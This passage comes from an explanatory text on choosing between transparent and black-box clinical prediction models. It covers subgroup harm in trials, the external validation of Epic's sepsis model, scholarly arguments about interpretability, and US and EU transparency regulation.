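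A trial can also show that a model helps patients on average even though it harms a subgroup. Suppose researchers test a pneumonia model on 10,000 patients and compare them with 10,000 who receive usual care. One patient in ten has asthma. The model improves care for everyone except the asthmatic patients, whom it sends home.

| Patients in each group | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with the model |
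|---|---|---|
| 9,000 without asthma | 900 | 720 |
| 1,000 with asthma | 80 | 120 |
| All 10,000 | 980 | 840 |

The trial is a success overall, with 140 fewer deaths, but the model has raised deaths among asthmatic patients by half. The researchers can discover this if they think to analyse those patients separately. If asthma affected only one patient in a hundred, the same proportional increase would mean 12 deaths instead of 8, a difference that occurs so often by chance that no trial of ordinary size would reveal the harm.

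Drug trials have the same problem, and doctors use the drugs anyway. However, nobody can look up in advance what a drug will do to every rare group of patients, whereas a doctor can read a transparent model's term for asthma before a trial begins. Doctors accepted aspirin without knowing how it worked because they had no equivalent drug that they did understand. A hospital that chooses a black box over an equally accurate transparent model gives up available information. London's argument is therefore strongest where no transparent model performs as well as the black box.

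### What testing caught in Epic's sepsis model

Testing can reveal a lot about a model, but it may come late, as it did for Epic's first sepsis model. Hundreds of American hospitals had the model before Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a large independent test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They used data from 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays (7%).

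The AUC was 0.63, well below the range that Epic had reported. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or two thirds. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alarms to find one with sepsis. The model added little to ordinary care, because doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the patients it caught. Those 183 made up 7% of all patients with sepsis.

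Nobody needed the formula to find any of this. But the results appeared 20 months after the last patient in the study entered hospital, and other hospitals were acting on the alarms in the meantime. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) lists the model as a documented case of an "accountability vacuum". By this she means that hospitals and companies often don't settle who must validate, monitor and correct a model, even where laws apply.

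Later research at Michigan found that the result depended heavily on when the testers read the score. In *NEJM AI* in 2024, Kamran, Wiens and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, little better than guessing, when they counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from patients whose doctors already suspected an infection. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that the model had used doctors' orders for antibiotics as an input until Epic removed them in an overhaul. A doctor who saw antibiotic orders in a list of the model's inputs would have known to test it on earlier scores.

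The case raises problems for both sides. The model passed its developer's tests, so calling a model "tested" is not enough without knowing who tested it and on which scores. But it was also a logistic regression, and its simple form did not make it work in other hospitals.

### From an accurate prediction to a healthier patient

Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that an accurate model doesn't necessarily improve patients' health. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor believes it, understands it and treats the patient differently as a result. Suppose a black box detects 90 of 100 cases of a disease, but doctors act on only half of its alarms, so they treat 45 patients. If a transparent model detects 85 cases and doctors act on 70% of its alarms, they treat about 60. The less accurate model helps more patients, even if the doctors' preference for it is irrational.

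They also think the preference may be reasonable, because doctors use models for different purposes. In a study by Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted a model to be as accurate as possible. Others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would judge for themselves. For the second group, understanding why the model picked an area could matter more than a slightly higher AUC.

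The argument assumes that doctors follow transparent models more readily or more wisely, and the evidence for that is thin. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people reject a program's advice even after seeing it do well, and note that this is more common when the program seems opaque. But for the claim that people must understand an algorithm, they quote a study that tested joke recommendations. In the apartment experiments, people did not follow the model more closely when they could see its formula. Doctors followed deliberately biased models even without heat maps, so they may trust a black box too much rather than too little.

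This weakens the case for transparency at the bedside without restoring the case for accuracy alone. A hospital can measure in a trial whether doctors would act on 50% or 70% of the alarms, and London himself asks for trials that measure patients' health. Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring substantial benefits and do not want to ban them. They object to a general rule of preferring the more accurate model.

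### Choosing between two tested models

Grote prefers models that are interpretable by design, but on certain conditions. He distinguishes a strong form, such as a short decision tree or a logistic regression, from a moderate form that combines a deep network with readable parts. He doubts that the strong form can replace deep networks on difficult images, so he favours the moderate form for such tasks. His main example is the prototype network for breast lumps by Barnett and colleagues. He notes that its AUC for predicting cancer was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91. He also says that researchers still have to show that such models reduce diagnostic errors and that their accuracy is comparable to that of unrestricted networks.

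If a transparent model is less accurate than a black-box one, Grote regards the choice between them as partly a value judgement. One hospital may want the model that performs very well under the right conditions but can fail badly. He would rather have one that people understand reasonably well and that performs consistently across hospitals. This preference is sensible where both kinds of model exist, but consistency has to be tested too, as Epic's logistic regression shows. Grote himself writes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work on new patients.

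Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, propose a simpler rule after interviewing 11 clinicians in the Netherlands: start with a transparent model, and use a black box only if it performs sufficiently better. This is the researchers' recommendation more than the clinicians', since only one of the ten who discussed types of explanation said that simple models should always come first. Three of eight said they trust a device once it has been tested, certified and approved, as they trust laboratory equipment. Their view is closer to London's position. Two of ten feared that a model with many rules would be too complicated to use on the spot. The sample was small and recruited by word of mouth.

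The rule is still useful because it requires developers to build the transparent model and find out what they would lose by using it. But it sets no threshold for how large a black box's lead must be. A hospital could decide this by counting patients instead of comparing AUCs. If the black box catches four more cases in every hundred at the same number of false alarms, the hospital can weigh those four patients against the ability to read and repair the model. It should count only a lead measured on patients from elsewhere or from a later period, since a lead in the developer's own data may come from a shortcut. Boosting's lead over the GA2M on readmission is too small to justify choosing a black box, but the much larger lead on a collection of skin images might be enough.

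### What regulators require

Neither American nor European rules require a clinical model to be transparent in the sense of a formula that people can read. They mostly require information about the model, such as its purpose, training data and test results.

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To be exempt, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information and support the professional's decision about a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

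The FDA explains this test in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. The FDA recommends that companies describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, which data they used to develop it and how well it performed in studies. The software should also show the doctor the patient information behind a recommendation and flag any important missing data. A points score can meet this test easily. For a deep network, a general description of the method may not tell a doctor why it made a particular recommendation. The FDA also considers whether the doctor has time to review the recommendation, which makes it hard for an emergency alarm to qualify.

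A model that fails the test can still be sold legally, but it counts as a medical device. Depending on its risk, the company may first have to give the FDA evidence that it is safe and effective. The FDA has authorised many image networks whose workings nobody can interpret. American law therefore gives companies a reason to make simple models reviewable, since those models can avoid device regulation, but it also lets companies offer evidence from testing instead.

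A separate American rule covers certified electronic health records, the kind that most hospitals use. Since January 2025, companies that supply a predictive model with such a record system have had to give users information on 31 points. These include the model's intended use, the uses to avoid, the patients in the training data, whether race is an input, the results of external validation and the schedule for updates. The rule does not require them to publish the model's weights. Under this rule, hospitals would have learned a good deal about Epic's first sepsis model, including whether anyone outside the company had tested it. In December 2025, the federal office responsible for the rule proposed removing these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation.

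The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to demanding transparency. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Systems for triaging emergency patients are also high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent" for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output.

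The Act does not define "sufficiently transparent" as readable. A company could try to comply by supplying a black box with thorough instructions and, where needed, tools that help doctors interpret its output. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, to December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, including medical devices.

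Article 86 gives patients a narrower right. If a hospital relies on one of the listed high-risk systems for a decision that seriously affects someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers emergency triage but not a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Even in triage, the hospital has to explain its decision but doesn't have to disclose the model's formula.
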